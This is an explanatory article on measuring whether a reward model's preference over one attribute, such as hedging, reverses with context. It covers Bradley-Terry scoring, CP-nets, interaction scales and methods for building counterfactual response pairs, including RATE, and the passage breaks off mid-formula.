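# Testing whether a reward model's preference over one attribute reverses with context

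## What does it mean for a reward model's preference to be independent of context?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number meant to reflect how good the response is. Companies that build language models use these scores to train a model towards high-scoring responses and to select the best-scoring response from several candidates. An attribute is a property that can take different values across responses, such as length, caution, formatting or accuracy. Saying that a reward model prefers one value of an attribute means only that the response with that value gets a higher score when the prompt and the rest of the response stay the same.

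The rest is the context, and the preference may change with it. A model might score a hedged answer (for example, one that opens with "I think") below an unhedged one in some contexts and above it in others. If the preference is the same in every context, decision theorists call this preferential independence. They defined the term for human choices among meals, holidays and computer systems, and the definition applies to reward models almost unchanged.

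### Where the scores come from

Training starts from choices. Raters, usually people, see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every item i has a hidden strength pᵢ above zero, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the form that reward models use:

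P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%.

Developers typically build a reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model. The layer maps the language model's internal state at the last token of the response to a single number, the score r. They then adjust the weights to minimize −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over all the raters' choices, where y_c is the response the rater chose and y_r is the one the rater rejected. This quantity decreases as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected response's score.

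The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not affect the loss. The constant could even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt. A score of 2.0 on one prompt and 1.4 on another therefore does not show which response is better. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) interprets scores only within a given prompt, where the original raters would more probably prefer the response with the higher score. The meaning of a one-point difference also varies between models.

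A reward model gives each response one number, so its scores always form a ranking. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the two main assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model as this transitivity and the reliance on score differences alone, and notes that real preferences violate both. For example, three raters with different rankings can produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can reproduce such a cycle, whatever formula links its scores to the choices.

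Unlike a reward model, an LLM judge is a general language model that receives written instructions, a prompt and one or two responses, and then writes a verdict. Lambert reproduces a well-known set of instructions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which tell the judge to compare two answers, explain its comparison briefly, disregard the answers' order and length, and end by choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. In this pairwise mode, the judge's input also includes the rival response and the order of the two, so its context is wider than a reward model's, and its separate verdicts need not fit into one ranking. A judge that grades each response alone (pointwise judging) is closer to a reward model, though its grades are usually coarser.

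### The formal definitions

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, define independence for a decision maker who ranks outcomes described by a set of attributes. Split the attributes into a group A and everything else, C. Let a₁ and a₂ stand for any two settings of A, let c₁ and c₂ stand for any two settings of C, and read ≿ as "is at least as good as". Then A is preferentially independent of C if and only if, for all such settings,

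a₁c₁ ≿ a₂c₁ if and only if a₁c₂ ≿ a₂c₂

A reward model's preference over an attribute is independent of context if it ranks the attribute's values in the same order whenever everything else is held fixed, whatever the setting. This is preference *ceteris paribus*, all else being equal. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an illustration from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He meant that it was better than a square table of much the same height, wood and price, not that any round table was better than any square table.

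For a reward model, "at least as good" becomes "scores at least as high". The difference r(a₁, c) − r(a₂, c) is the simple effect of the attribute in context c, and independence requires its sign, but not its size, to be the same in every context. If the simple effect is positive in one context and negative in another, the preference has reversed. If it is nonzero in one context and exactly zero in another, a preference has become indifference, which strictly speaking also breaks independence but is not a reversal. Exact ties are rare among scores with many decimal places and much more common among judges that may answer "tie". Psychologists also use "preference reversal" for choices that change with the method of asking, such as naming a maximum price for an item or comparing two priced offers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) puts both of these kinds of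 question to language models.

Because independence must hold for all contexts, one pair of contexts with opposite signs refutes it, but no finite number of agreeing contexts proves it. *Enriching a CP-Net by Asymmetric Merging* (Henckens, Mohajeri Parizi and Sileno, 2021) describes how to "unfold" an independent preference into a list that repeats the same ordering under every possible condition. Such a list is folded back into one unconditional preference only if its conditions cover every case. An experimenter who measures a reward model fills in this list one context at a time, and usually has to stop long before covering them all.

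Independence also does not determine the full ranking of answers. Suppose a model prefers correct answers to wrong ones regardless of length, and brief answers to long ones regardless of correctness. It must then rank a brief correct answer first and a long wrong one last, but a long correct answer could rank above or below a brief wrong one. Boutilier and colleagues point out that settling this comparison requires a stronger assumption, that each attribute adds a fixed amount to the total.

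Conditional preferential independence brings in a third group of attributes, H, held at some setting h. A is conditionally preferentially independent of C given h if and only if, for all settings of A and C,

a₁c₁h ≿ a₂c₁h if and only if a₁c₂h ≿ a₂c₂h

So the C attributes don't affect the ranking when H is fixed. Suppose a reward model's preference about hedging depends on whether the answer is correct but, when correctness is fixed, does not depend on length. Its preference over hedging is then conditionally independent of length given correctness. The property can hold at one setting of H and fail at another. For example, length might not affect the preference about hedging among correct answers but affect it a good deal among wrong ones. Boutilier and colleagues call this independence given the attribute itself only if it holds at every setting.

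### A worked example: hedging and correctness

Four possible responses to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" are "The capital is Canberra", "I think the capital is Canberra", "The capital is Sydney" and "I think the capital is Sydney". They form a two-by-two set because they cover every combination of correct or incorrect and hedged or unhedged, and are otherwise as alike as possible. A reward model might give them the following scores, which are invented for illustration.

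| | Unhedged | Hedged | Effect of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Effect of correctness | +3.0 | +1.8 | |

Hedging lowers the reward model's score for the correct answer by 0.6 points and raises its score for the wrong answer by the same amount. Because the effect changes sign, the model's preference over hedging depends on whether the answer is correct. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts that raters would choose the plain version of the correct answer over the hedged one about 65% of the time, and the hedged version of the wrong answer over the plain one equally often.

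In the columns, correctness adds 3.0 points to an unhedged answer and 1.8 to a hedged one. Both effects are positive, so the preference for correct answers is independent of hedging, even though the preference about hedging is not independent of correctness. The interaction is 1.2 points whether one subtracts the hedging effects from each other or the correctness effects. That is large enough to reverse a small effect of hedging, but it only slightly reduces a large effect of correctness.

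The effects of hedging in the two rows, −0.6 and +0.6, average to zero. A model whose scores did not depend on hedging would also average zero, even though the two models respond differently to hedging in every answer. The average also depends on the mix of answers in the test material. For the same model, it is −0.36 with four correct answers for every wrong one, and +0.36 with four wrong answers for every correct one. A developer who uses the model to pick between two versions of a particular answer needs the sign of the effect in that answer's row, which an average over rows does not give.

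Published measurements often take the form of such an average. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on 183 question-and-response pairs. Each question asked for the capital of a country, and each response was only an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. The model penalized hedging heavily, but because the responses contained no answers, we can't tell from these scores whether the penalty would shrink or become a bonus if a wrong answer followed.

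### Drawing the dependence: CP-nets

Boutilier and colleagues record such patterns in a graph called a conditional preference network, or CP-net. Each attribute is a node. An arrow runs from one attribute to another when the value of the first can affect the preference over the second; the first is then a "parent" of the second. Each node has a table that ranks its values for each combination of its parents' values, all else being equal. Given its parents, each attribute is conditionally preferentially independent of all the others.

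Their first example is a dinner. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine, but prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. The CP-net has two nodes and an arrow from soup to wine. Its tables fix a complete ranking:

1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

Each step in the list changes a single attribute. The wine table ranks the first dinner above the second and the third above the fourth. The step from second to third keeps the red wine and changes the soup, so the soup table determines their order. Boutilier and colleagues were somewhat surprised that a dinner with the wrong wine always ranks above a dinner with the wrong soup, although nobody stated that soup matters more. The preference over soup, the parent attribute, takes priority because of how the tables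 combine.

The hedging example fits a CP-net with one node for correctness, one for hedging, and an arrow from correctness to hedging. The correctness table has one line, correct over wrong. The hedging table has two: unhedged over hedged if the answer is correct, and hedged over unhedged if it is wrong. Together, the tables give the same order as the scores: correct and unhedged (2.0), correct and hedged (1.4), wrong and hedged (−0.4), wrong and unhedged (−1.0). The CP-net represents only this order, not the distances between scores, so any other four scores in the same order would produce the same CP-net.

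In a second dinner example with a larger graph, the main course affects the choice of soup, which affects the choice of wine. The diner's preference over wine is conditionally independent of the main course given the soup. In another example, a person prefers a red shirt when jacket and trousers have the same colour and a white shirt when they differ, so predicting the preferred shirt requires knowing the colours of both garments. An experimenter who varied hedging and one other attribute at a time could misread this kind of dependence, which is one reason methods exist for learning CP-nets from queries.

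Arrows can also run both ways between two attributes, so that the preference over each depends on the other. Suppose a judge prefers correct-unhedged answers to correct-hedged ones, correct-hedged to wrong-hedged, wrong-hedged to wrong-unhedged, and wrong-unhedged to correct-unhedged. Its preference over hedging reverses with correctness, its preference over correctness reverses with hedging, and its four choices form a cycle. Boutilier and colleagues call such a network unsatisfiable, because no ranking agrees with it. A pairwise judge can produce this cycle, but a reward model can't, because the four score differences around the cycle must add up to zero and so can't all be positive. Preferences can also reverse without forming a cycle, as the soup-and-wine diner's transitive preferences do.

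### Context in the response and context in the prompt

In the hedging example, the context is part of the response. All four answers reply to the same question, so their scores are all comparable, and it makes sense to ask whether the preference over either attribute is independent of the other.

Context can also be part of the prompt. Suppose one user asks for a one-sentence answer, another asks for a full explanation, and an experimenter scores a brief and a long response to each. This again gives four scores, but only the two comparisons between brief and long responses to the same prompt measure preference. Comparing the brief response's scores across the two prompts does not, partly because training never fixed how high scores for one prompt should be relative to another, and partly because no user is choosing between prompts. In CP-net terms, the request is a parent of length but has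 no preference table of its own.

*More-or-Less CP-Networks* (Yaman and desJardins, 2012) gives everyday examples of preferences that depend on context, where the context is either part of the situation or another feature of the thing being judged. A traveller prefers Paris to Orlando except when travelling with children, who are part of the situation much as a request is part of a prompt. An online auctioneer wants a high price when selling and a low one when buying. He accepts a cheque for payments up to 50 dollars but wants a credit card for larger ones, so the context is the amount, which is another feature of the same deal.

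Correctness is an awkward case because it depends on both the response and the prompt. For example, "Canberra" is the right answer if the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, but not if it asks for the capital of New Zealand. A tester can change correctness by editing either the answer or the question, but only editing the answer lets all four responses share one prompt.

### Required and unwanted reversals

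The auctioneer's preference over prices should flip between buying and selling, and a bidding program that always favoured high prices would be useless to him when he was buying. A reversal that the prompt or the stated preference calls for is a required reversal. An unwanted reversal comes from a feature that should not affect the choice. If a model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in plain text but the unhedged version when the same answer appeared as a bulleted list, the signs would follow the same pattern as in the worked example, but the reversal would be a defect. Because the scores do not distinguish the two cases, someone has to state beforehand which order is right.

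For hedging, an experiment with people gives some support for the order in the example. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 participants saw trivia questions with the opening words of a system's reply and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones only about 10% of the time. Later rounds of the study gave participants one point for relying on a correct answer, took one away for relying on a wrong one, and gave nothing for looking it up. With that scoring and those rates, a plain answer earns the user an average of about +0.9 points when correct and −0.9 when wrong, and a hedged answer about +0.1 and −0.1. Hedging therefore lowers the average score by about 0.8 points when the answer is correct and raises it by about 0.8 when the answer is wrong. The exact figures depend on the scoring rule, but the signs would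 be the same under any rule that scores relying on a correct answer above looking it up and relying on a wrong answer below looking it up.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses the same order as its standard: a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. It applies this standard only to reward models that are capable of the task, which is fair because a model that cannot tell Canberra from Sydney has no basis for treating a hedge on one differently from a hedge on the other. If the effect of correctness in a two-by-two set is near zero, a missing reversal may reflect an inability to judge correctness rather than a dislike of hedging. All the reward models in the study significantly preferred wrong answers without the hedge, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was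 hedged. Their preference should have reversed for wrong answers, so its independence from context was a fault. The paper's correction to the models produced a reversal. Afterwards, they preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly without any hedges, and hedged answers on questions they had ranked incorrectly.

LLM judges from 2024 behaved much like the uncorrected reward models. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a response to mark as correct or incorrect, with and without added phrases of doubt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct responses without a hedge and 47.8% with one. For wrong responses, its acceptance rate fell from 53.2% to 12.8%. Hedging lowered acceptance in both cases, so the preference did not reverse. The much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct showed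 smaller drops, from 94.8% to 91.8% for correct responses and from 32.1% to 23.8% for wrong ones. The smaller judge accepted hedged correct responses less often than plain wrong ones, though comparisons between correct and wrong responses are rougher here than in a true two-by-two set because the two groups came from different questions.

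## When is an interaction between attributes a reversal?

An interaction is any difference between an attribute's simple effects in two contexts. Every reversal is an interaction, but an interaction may also be a preference that gets stronger or weaker without changing direction. Four scores are enough to measure one. If a₁ and a₂ are the attribute's two values and c₁ and c₂ are two contexts, the interaction is

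D = [r(a₁, c₁) − r(a₂, c₁)] − [r(a₁, c₂) − r(a₂, c₂)]

D is the mixed second difference, a difference between two differences. If the attribute and the context each add a fixed amount to the score, so that r(a, c) = f(a) + g(c), then both brackets equal f(a₁) − f(a₂) and D is zero.

Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this measure to reward functions inferred from visitors' paths through a museum gallery. For each pair of exhibits, they calculated the reward at all four combinations of low and high distance from the two exhibits, holding the other 13 features at their medians, and computed D from these rewards. In their best-fitting model, D was larger for pairs of exhibits that the same visitors tended to approach (a correlation of 0.52). But a large D could mean either that being near one exhibit increases the reward for being near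 the other, or that it turns that reward into a penalty.

Telling these apart requires looking at the simple effects. Suppose the two values of an attribute score 1 and 2 in one context and 4 and 8 in another. The second value scores higher in both contexts, by 1 point and by 4, so D is 3 points in size but nothing has reversed. If two effects have the same sign, subtracting one from the other gives a D smaller in size than the larger effect, but if they have opposite signs, their sizes add up. So if neither effect is zero, there is a reversal exactly when D is larger in size than both. In the earlier example, the effects of hedging are −0.6 and +0.6, which is a reversal because D is 1.2, larger in size than either effect.

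### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Base-2 logarithms turn the scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 into 0, 1, 2 and 3. The second value now scores 1 point higher in both contexts, and D is zero. The attribute matters four times as much in the second context on the raw scale, but equally in both on the logarithmic scale, because changing from the first value to the second doubles the raw score in each context.

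A strictly increasing transformation of the scores cannot remove a reversal. It leaves the higher-scoring response higher, so each simple effect keeps its sign.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made this distinction for memory experiments. He imagined testing people's recall after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions, and finding that the share of correct answers fell further in the second. This result alone wouldn't show that the stored information lost quality faster in the second condition, because the share of correct answers might not rise in proportion to quality. Loftus drew four curves that could relate the two. With two of them, quality also fell faster in the second condition. With the third it fell equally fast in both, and with the fourth it fell faster in the first.

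In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call an interaction removable if some increasing transformation makes it disappear. Their example is a 100 km car journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Whether the two changes are equal therefore depends on whether the journey is measured by speed or by time.

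With two values of each attribute, an interaction is nonremovable if the preference over either attribute reverses, so an experimenter has to check both. In the hedging example, the interaction is nonremovable because the preference over hedging reverses. Someone who looked only at the effects of correctness, which are both positive, might think it was removable.

Researchers often overlook the distinction between removable and nonremovable interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classed only four as nonremovable. They also showed invented results with a removable interaction to 100 psychology students and academics, and only four recognized that it was removable.

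The same problem can affect averages. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) argues that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design (the overall effect of each attribute and the interaction) is always uninterpretable. To compare the three on the same scale, one can add each attribute's two simple effects instead of averaging them. For the scores 1, 2, 4 and 8, this gives 5 for the attribute, 9 for the context and 3 for the interaction, which is the effect that the logarithm removed. In the hedging example, it gives 0 for hedging, 4.8 for correctness and 1.2 for the interaction, so the overall effect of hedging is the one to distrust. Raising the top score from 2.0 to 3.0 would change the average effect of hedging from zero to −0.5, while lowering the bottom score from −1.0 to −2.0 would change it to +0.5. Either change would preserve both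 the order of the four responses and the reversal.

### What an order of responses can establish

These results come from conjoint measurement, a branch of measurement theory. Tversky (1967) described its central problem, which is to start with only the order of some combinations and find a scale for each factor so that a stated rule, such as adding, reproduces that order. Loftus took his definition of a crossover from Krantz and Tversky (1971), and Wagenmakers and colleagues also cite Luce and Tukey (1964). A reversal breaks preferential independence, the first condition for an additive scale, so no additive scale can fit it.

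A rule that multiplies can fit some reversals. Luce and Narens (1983) note that physics usually represents such combinations as products of positive numbers, and that taking logarithms turns the products into sums without changing the order. For example, the scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 are products of the context's contribution, 1 or 4, and the attribute's contribution, 1 or 2. If the context's contribution can also be negative, taking logarithms no longer works. A negative contribution reverses the order of the attribute's values, and a contribution of zero makes them all tie. In every context, then, the order is the same, exactly opposite, or a complete tie, a pattern measurement theorists call sign dependence. The auctioneer's preference over prices fits this pattern.

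When an attribute has only two values, every reversal fits sign dependence, because two values have only one opposite order. With three values, some reversals don't fit. Suppose a reward model ranks short answers above medium ones and medium above long for one request, and reverses that order for a second. A single preference about length that changes sign would explain both rankings. It would not explain a third request for which the model ranks medium answers first, and the tester would then need a separate ranking for each request.

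With three values, an interaction can also be nonremovable without any reversal. Loftus gives a hypothetical table of response probabilities for two factors with three levels each.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column from top to bottom, so neither factor's order ever changes. Suppose some transformation made the two factors add. Cell rb is higher than qc, so moving from q to r must add more than moving from b to c. Cell qa is higher than pb, so moving from p to q must add more than moving from a to b. Moving from p to r must therefore add more than moving from a to c, so ra should be higher than pc. But ra is 0.50 and pc is 0.55. The condition that the first two inequalities imply the third is called double cancellation, and Loftus shows that lowering pc to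 0.40 would satisfy it.

A tester could apply double cancellation to a reward model by crossing, say, three lengths with three degrees of hedging. Both attributes would have to belong to the response, because double cancellation compares cells that differ in both row and column. Those comparisons would be meaningless if the rows were different prompts.

### Scores from different prompts

Simple effects can be compared between prompts, even though Bradley-Terry training leaves a free constant for each prompt that makes raw scores incomparable. If the two contexts are two prompts, each bracket of D is a difference between two scores for the same prompt, so that prompt's constant cancels.

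A constant added to every score on a prompt cancels when one score is subtracted from another, but not if logarithms are taken first. Suppose a brief and a long answer score 1 and 2 on one prompt, and 4 and 8 on another. The base-2 logarithms differ by 1 on both prompts, so there is no interaction on the log scale. Subtracting 3 from both scores on the second prompt gives 1 and 5, and the model still predicts that raters would choose the long answer about 73% of the time on the first prompt and 98% on the second. But the logarithms on the second prompt now differ by about 2.3, so the interaction returns. Subtracting 5 instead would leave a score of −1, which has no logarithm. The transformation that worked when all four responses shared a prompt worked on the original scores here only because the second prompt's constant happened to have the right value.

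Whether a change from a 1-point lead to a 4-point lead matters depends on how a developer uses the model. It matters if the developer uses the scores to predict raters' preferences, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts each lead into a probability. If the developer only picks the highest-scoring response to each prompt, only a reversal matters, because it changes which version the developer picks. Dividing all the second prompt's scores by 4 would make the two leads equal without changing any pick.

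### Win rates flatten large differences

Evaluators often report a win rate instead of a score. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a response wins against a rival. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first point of a lead in score raises the win rate by 23 percentage points, but the fourth raises it by only 3, from about 95% to 98%.

Converting scores to win rates can create an interaction where the scores have none. Suppose adding a summary raises an answer's score by one point on every prompt, and an experimenter compares the answer with and without the summary against a fixed rival. On prompts where the rival matches the original answer, the summary raises the win rate from 50% to 73%. On prompts where the rival is three points worse, it raises the win rate from 95% to 98%. From the win rates alone, the experimenter could mistakenly conclude that a summary adds little to the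 score when the rival is weak.

Loftus found that S-shaped curves like this one are no better than an unknown increasing curve for interpreting interactions, because they bend one way at the bottom and the other way at the top. But an experimenter who knows the exact curve can undo it and analyze the underlying quantity directly. For Bradley-Terry win rates, the margin is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so 95.3% and 98.2% convert back to margins of 3 and 4.

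The choice of scale can change the interpretation of real results. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, hedging lowered the rate at which Llama-3-70B-Instruct accepted responses by 3.0 percentage points for correct responses and 8.3 for wrong ones, so the judge seems to penalize hedges much more heavily on wrong answers. In log-odds, however, the drops are about 0.49 for correct responses and 0.41 for wrong ones, which makes the penalty slightly heavier on correct answers. Neither scale is obviously the right one for a judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect, but on both scales hedging lowers acceptance of correct and wrong responses.

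Win rates near 100% are also hard to interpret. If an answer beats its rival 99% of the time with or without a summary, the model may be indifferent to the summary, or the rival may be too weak to reveal a preference. Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction "borderline nonremovable" when one simple effect appears to be zero. An effect of exactly zero would stay zero on any scale, but an experiment with win rates near 100% has little power to distinguish zero from a small effect. A stronger rival, or a direct comparison of the answer with and without the summary, would give a better measurement. In a direct comparison, a reversal is a win rate above 50% in one context and below 50% in the other.

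Converting reward margins to predicted win rates doesn't change which version the model prefers on any single prompt, but it can change which version it prefers on average. Suppose a hedged answer leads by 1 point on three prompts and trails by 5 on a fourth. Its average margin is −0.5, which favors the other version, but its average predicted win rate is 55%, which favors the hedged one. A tester who compares averages across contexts can therefore find a reversal on one scale and none on the other, and should also count the signs set by set.

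### How large must a reversal be?

Almost every simple effect has a sign, because reward models rarely produce exact ties. A change from +0.02 to −0.02 is a reversal by definition, but it moves the predicted win rate only from 50.5% to 49.5%. Substituting a synonym might move the score by more than that. A tester can exclude such cases by setting a minimum margin m and counting a reversal only if the two effects have opposite signs and are both at least m in size. This margin is separate from a significance test, which checks whether an effect differs from zero.

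The six two-by-two sets below are invented to show how the choice of m affects the count.

| Set | Effect in first context | Effect in second context | Largest m at which it counts as a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.4 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | +0.7 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | +0.05 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| E | +1.5 | +1.1 | none |
| F | +0.8 | +0.3 | none |

With no minimum margin, four of the six sets reverse. A minimum of 0.2 or 0.5 leaves two, and a minimum of 1 leaves one. Sets C and D both drop out at 0.2. The model's preference is weak in both contexts of set D, but in set C it is clear in one context and nearly vanishes in the other. Reporting set C as "no reversal" would hide a large interaction, so near-ties are better reported as a separate category.

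The reversal rate also depends on the denominator, so two studies with the same scores could publish very different rates. At a margin of 0.5, two of the six sets are clear reversals, a rate of one-third. The rate is two-thirds if we count only the three sets (A, B and E) in which both effects reach the margin, meaning the model has a clear preference in both contexts.

Requiring a minimum margin makes the test depend on the scale of a model's scores, which a test for a sign change alone does not. If a developer halved all of a model's scores, every ranking would stay the same, but the effects in set B would shrink to +0.35 and −0.3 and fall below a margin of 0.5. A fixed number of points is therefore a poor standard for comparing models. A tester could instead set the margin as a predicted win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 55% corresponds to a margin of 0.2, 60% to about 0.4 and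 75% to about 1.1. This method is only as good as the match between the model's predicted probabilities and raters' actual choices. A tester could also divide each effect by the typical score difference between two responses to the same prompt, which cancels any uniform rescaling. The cutoff is still a judgment under either method, but readers can see how much the results depend on it if the tester fixes it before seeing the scores and reports the counts at several other values.

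## How are response pairs built that differ in one attribute?

A simple effect measures an attribute only if the two responses are otherwise alike, which is hard to arrange in text. Lengthening an answer, for example, means adding words, which have their own tone and format and usually add information.

An unintended difference matters more to a test for reversals than to a test for interactions. Suppose the hedged response in every pair also has better spelling, and the reward model adds a bonus k for this in every context. If the true effects of hedging in two contexts are e₁ and e₂, the measured effects are e₁ + k and e₂ + k. The bonus cancels out of the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, but it can change the sign of either effect. If k is 0.8, true effects of +0.5 and −0.5 are measured as +1.3 and +0.3, which hides a real reversal. True effects of −0.2 and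 −1.0 are measured as +0.6 and −0.2, which falsely looks like a reversal.

### Four ways to build a pair

The oldest method is to have people edit the text by hand. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, gave editors labelled documents and asked them to revise each one to fit a different label, such as "negative" instead of "positive", while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that experts do the editing, and found that for many common benchmarks, some 1,000 edited examples could be produced in about a person-week. They also advise against looking at a model's outputs while editing, because this biases the examples towards that model's quirks. For a reward model, this means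 finishing all the pairs before scoring any.

A careful editor can keep the topic, the facts and most of the wording, but often has to make other changes to keep the text coherent. To turn one negative film review positive, Gardner and colleagues changed the descriptions of the premise and the jokes as well as the verdict. Editors can also change too little. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that editors who rely on simple patterns may alter only some of the features that matter. For example, someone who deletes "I think" but leaves "probably" in the next sentence has only partly removed the hedging.

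Templates keep every character the same except in one slot, as when a tester puts "I think" in front of a fixed answer. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) ran nearly this kind of test in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. They collected 110 evasive replies such as "What do you mean?", each paired with a version that contained "the hell", and counted how often reward models preferred the rude version. The rate was 75% for a model based on Pythia, 51% and 56% for two based on DeBERTa, and 30% and 15% for two larger models. For the model at 51%, adding the phrase raised the score in about 56 pairs and did not raise it in the other 54. The direction of the effect evidently varied with the context, but the test didn't vary any one feature of the context, so it can't show which feature was responsible.

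A template tests only one wording, and a reward model may score "I think" differently from "probably". The inserted words may also fit some responses badly. Simple substitution doesn't work for attributes such as helpfulness, which have no fixed wording.

A language model can cheaply rewrite a response to change almost any attribute that an instruction can describe. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. But language models also tend to correct spelling, tidy formatting and alter tone, even when told to change only the target attribute.

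The remaining method keeps both responses fixed and changes the prompt, as the benchmark RMGAP does. The responses may differ in many ways, but those differences are the same under both prompts, so if the model's choice reverses, the change in the prompt must have caused it. It is harder to tell which attribute the reversal concerns. If the long answer is also more accurate than the brief one, the model might prefer it for either reason when the user asks for an expert's answer. The edit to the prompt can also change more than one thing. "I've only got a minute" signals that the user wants a brief answer, but it also sets an informal tone. A tester can reduce the first problem by using a template or a rewrite to make the two responses, and the second by wording each request in several ways.

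### Changing an attribute or searching for a flip

These methods start from a named attribute and measure how changing it affects the score. Researchers who want to explain a particular choice often look instead for a small edit that would have flipped it. Jiang and colleagues call an edited response a counterfactual if it flips the reward model's choice between two responses, and a semifactual if the choice stays the same. Their method combines the two approaches, because each edit targets one of 15 named attributes, such as clarity or verbosity. GPT-4o identifies the words in a response that bear on the attribute, then rewrites the response around those words to make the preferred response worse or the other one better.

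In 150 comparisons from each of three datasets, this produced flips in both directions for 69%, 80% and 33%, compared with 22%, 21% and 4% for random edits by the same language model. Smaller edits flip fewer choices. On the harmlessness dataset, allowing changes only at the identified words reduced the average edit distance from 0.65 to 0.48 and the share of comparisons with flips in both directions from 69% to 49%. *iFlip* (2026), which repeatedly revises a text to change a classifier's label, reports a similar trade-off, with a 78.8% gain in successful flips and a loss of about 5% in similarity to the original.

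A flip of this kind depends on the gap between the two original responses as well as on the attribute, so it is not a reversal in the sense used here. Suppose an edit lowers the preferred response's score from 2.0 to 1.7. The choice flips if the rival scores 1.8 but not if it scores 0.5, although the attribute has the same effect in both cases. Semifactuals also mix score increases with decreases, which a test for reversals must tell apart. If an edit meant to make the preferred response worse raises its score instead, the choice stays the same and the edit counts as a semifactual, a limitation that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

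The edit instructions are another problem because they require a response that is better or worse than its rival both overall and on the named attribute. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reuses these instructions and adds that only the attribute should change, but still requires a response that is better than its rival. A language model could meet that requirement by improving something else. Asking for a response that is "better" in verbosity also assumes that we know whether longer or shorter is better in this context, which is what a test for reversals is meant to find out. An instruction such as "Make this longer" avoids that assumption.

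Searching for flips is still a useful way to find attributes worth testing. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose behaviors that might explain a reward model's choice, then tested each proposal by adding the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In the best results for a reward model called FsfairX, adding the behavior raised the score for 65% of proposals, removing it lowered the score for 59%, and both happened for 48%. About one proposal in six therefore raised the score when the behavior was added but didn't lower it when the behavior was removed. The effect of those behaviors may depend on context, or the rewriter may have improved the text with every edit, which would make additions more likely to raise the score and removals less likely to lower it.

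### RATE, step by step

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) addresses this second possibility. Let W be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Let R(y) be the reward model's score for response y to a given prompt, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that sets W to w.

The naive comparison, which uses no rewrites, subtracts the average score of responses without the attribute from the average score of responses with it. If the attribute is sentiment and the negative reviews also contain more typos, the difference mixes the effects of sentiment and typos, and collecting more reviews of the same kind doesn't separate them.

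The single-rewrite comparison pairs each response with its own rewrite:

- if y has the attribute: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks the attribute: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

Rewriting a response to change one attribute keeps the topic and most of the content the same, but each pair then contains one rewritten response and one original.

Reber and colleagues remove that difference by rewriting the rewrite back to the original value of the attribute, and then leaving the original out of the comparison:

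- if y has the attribute: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks the attribute: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

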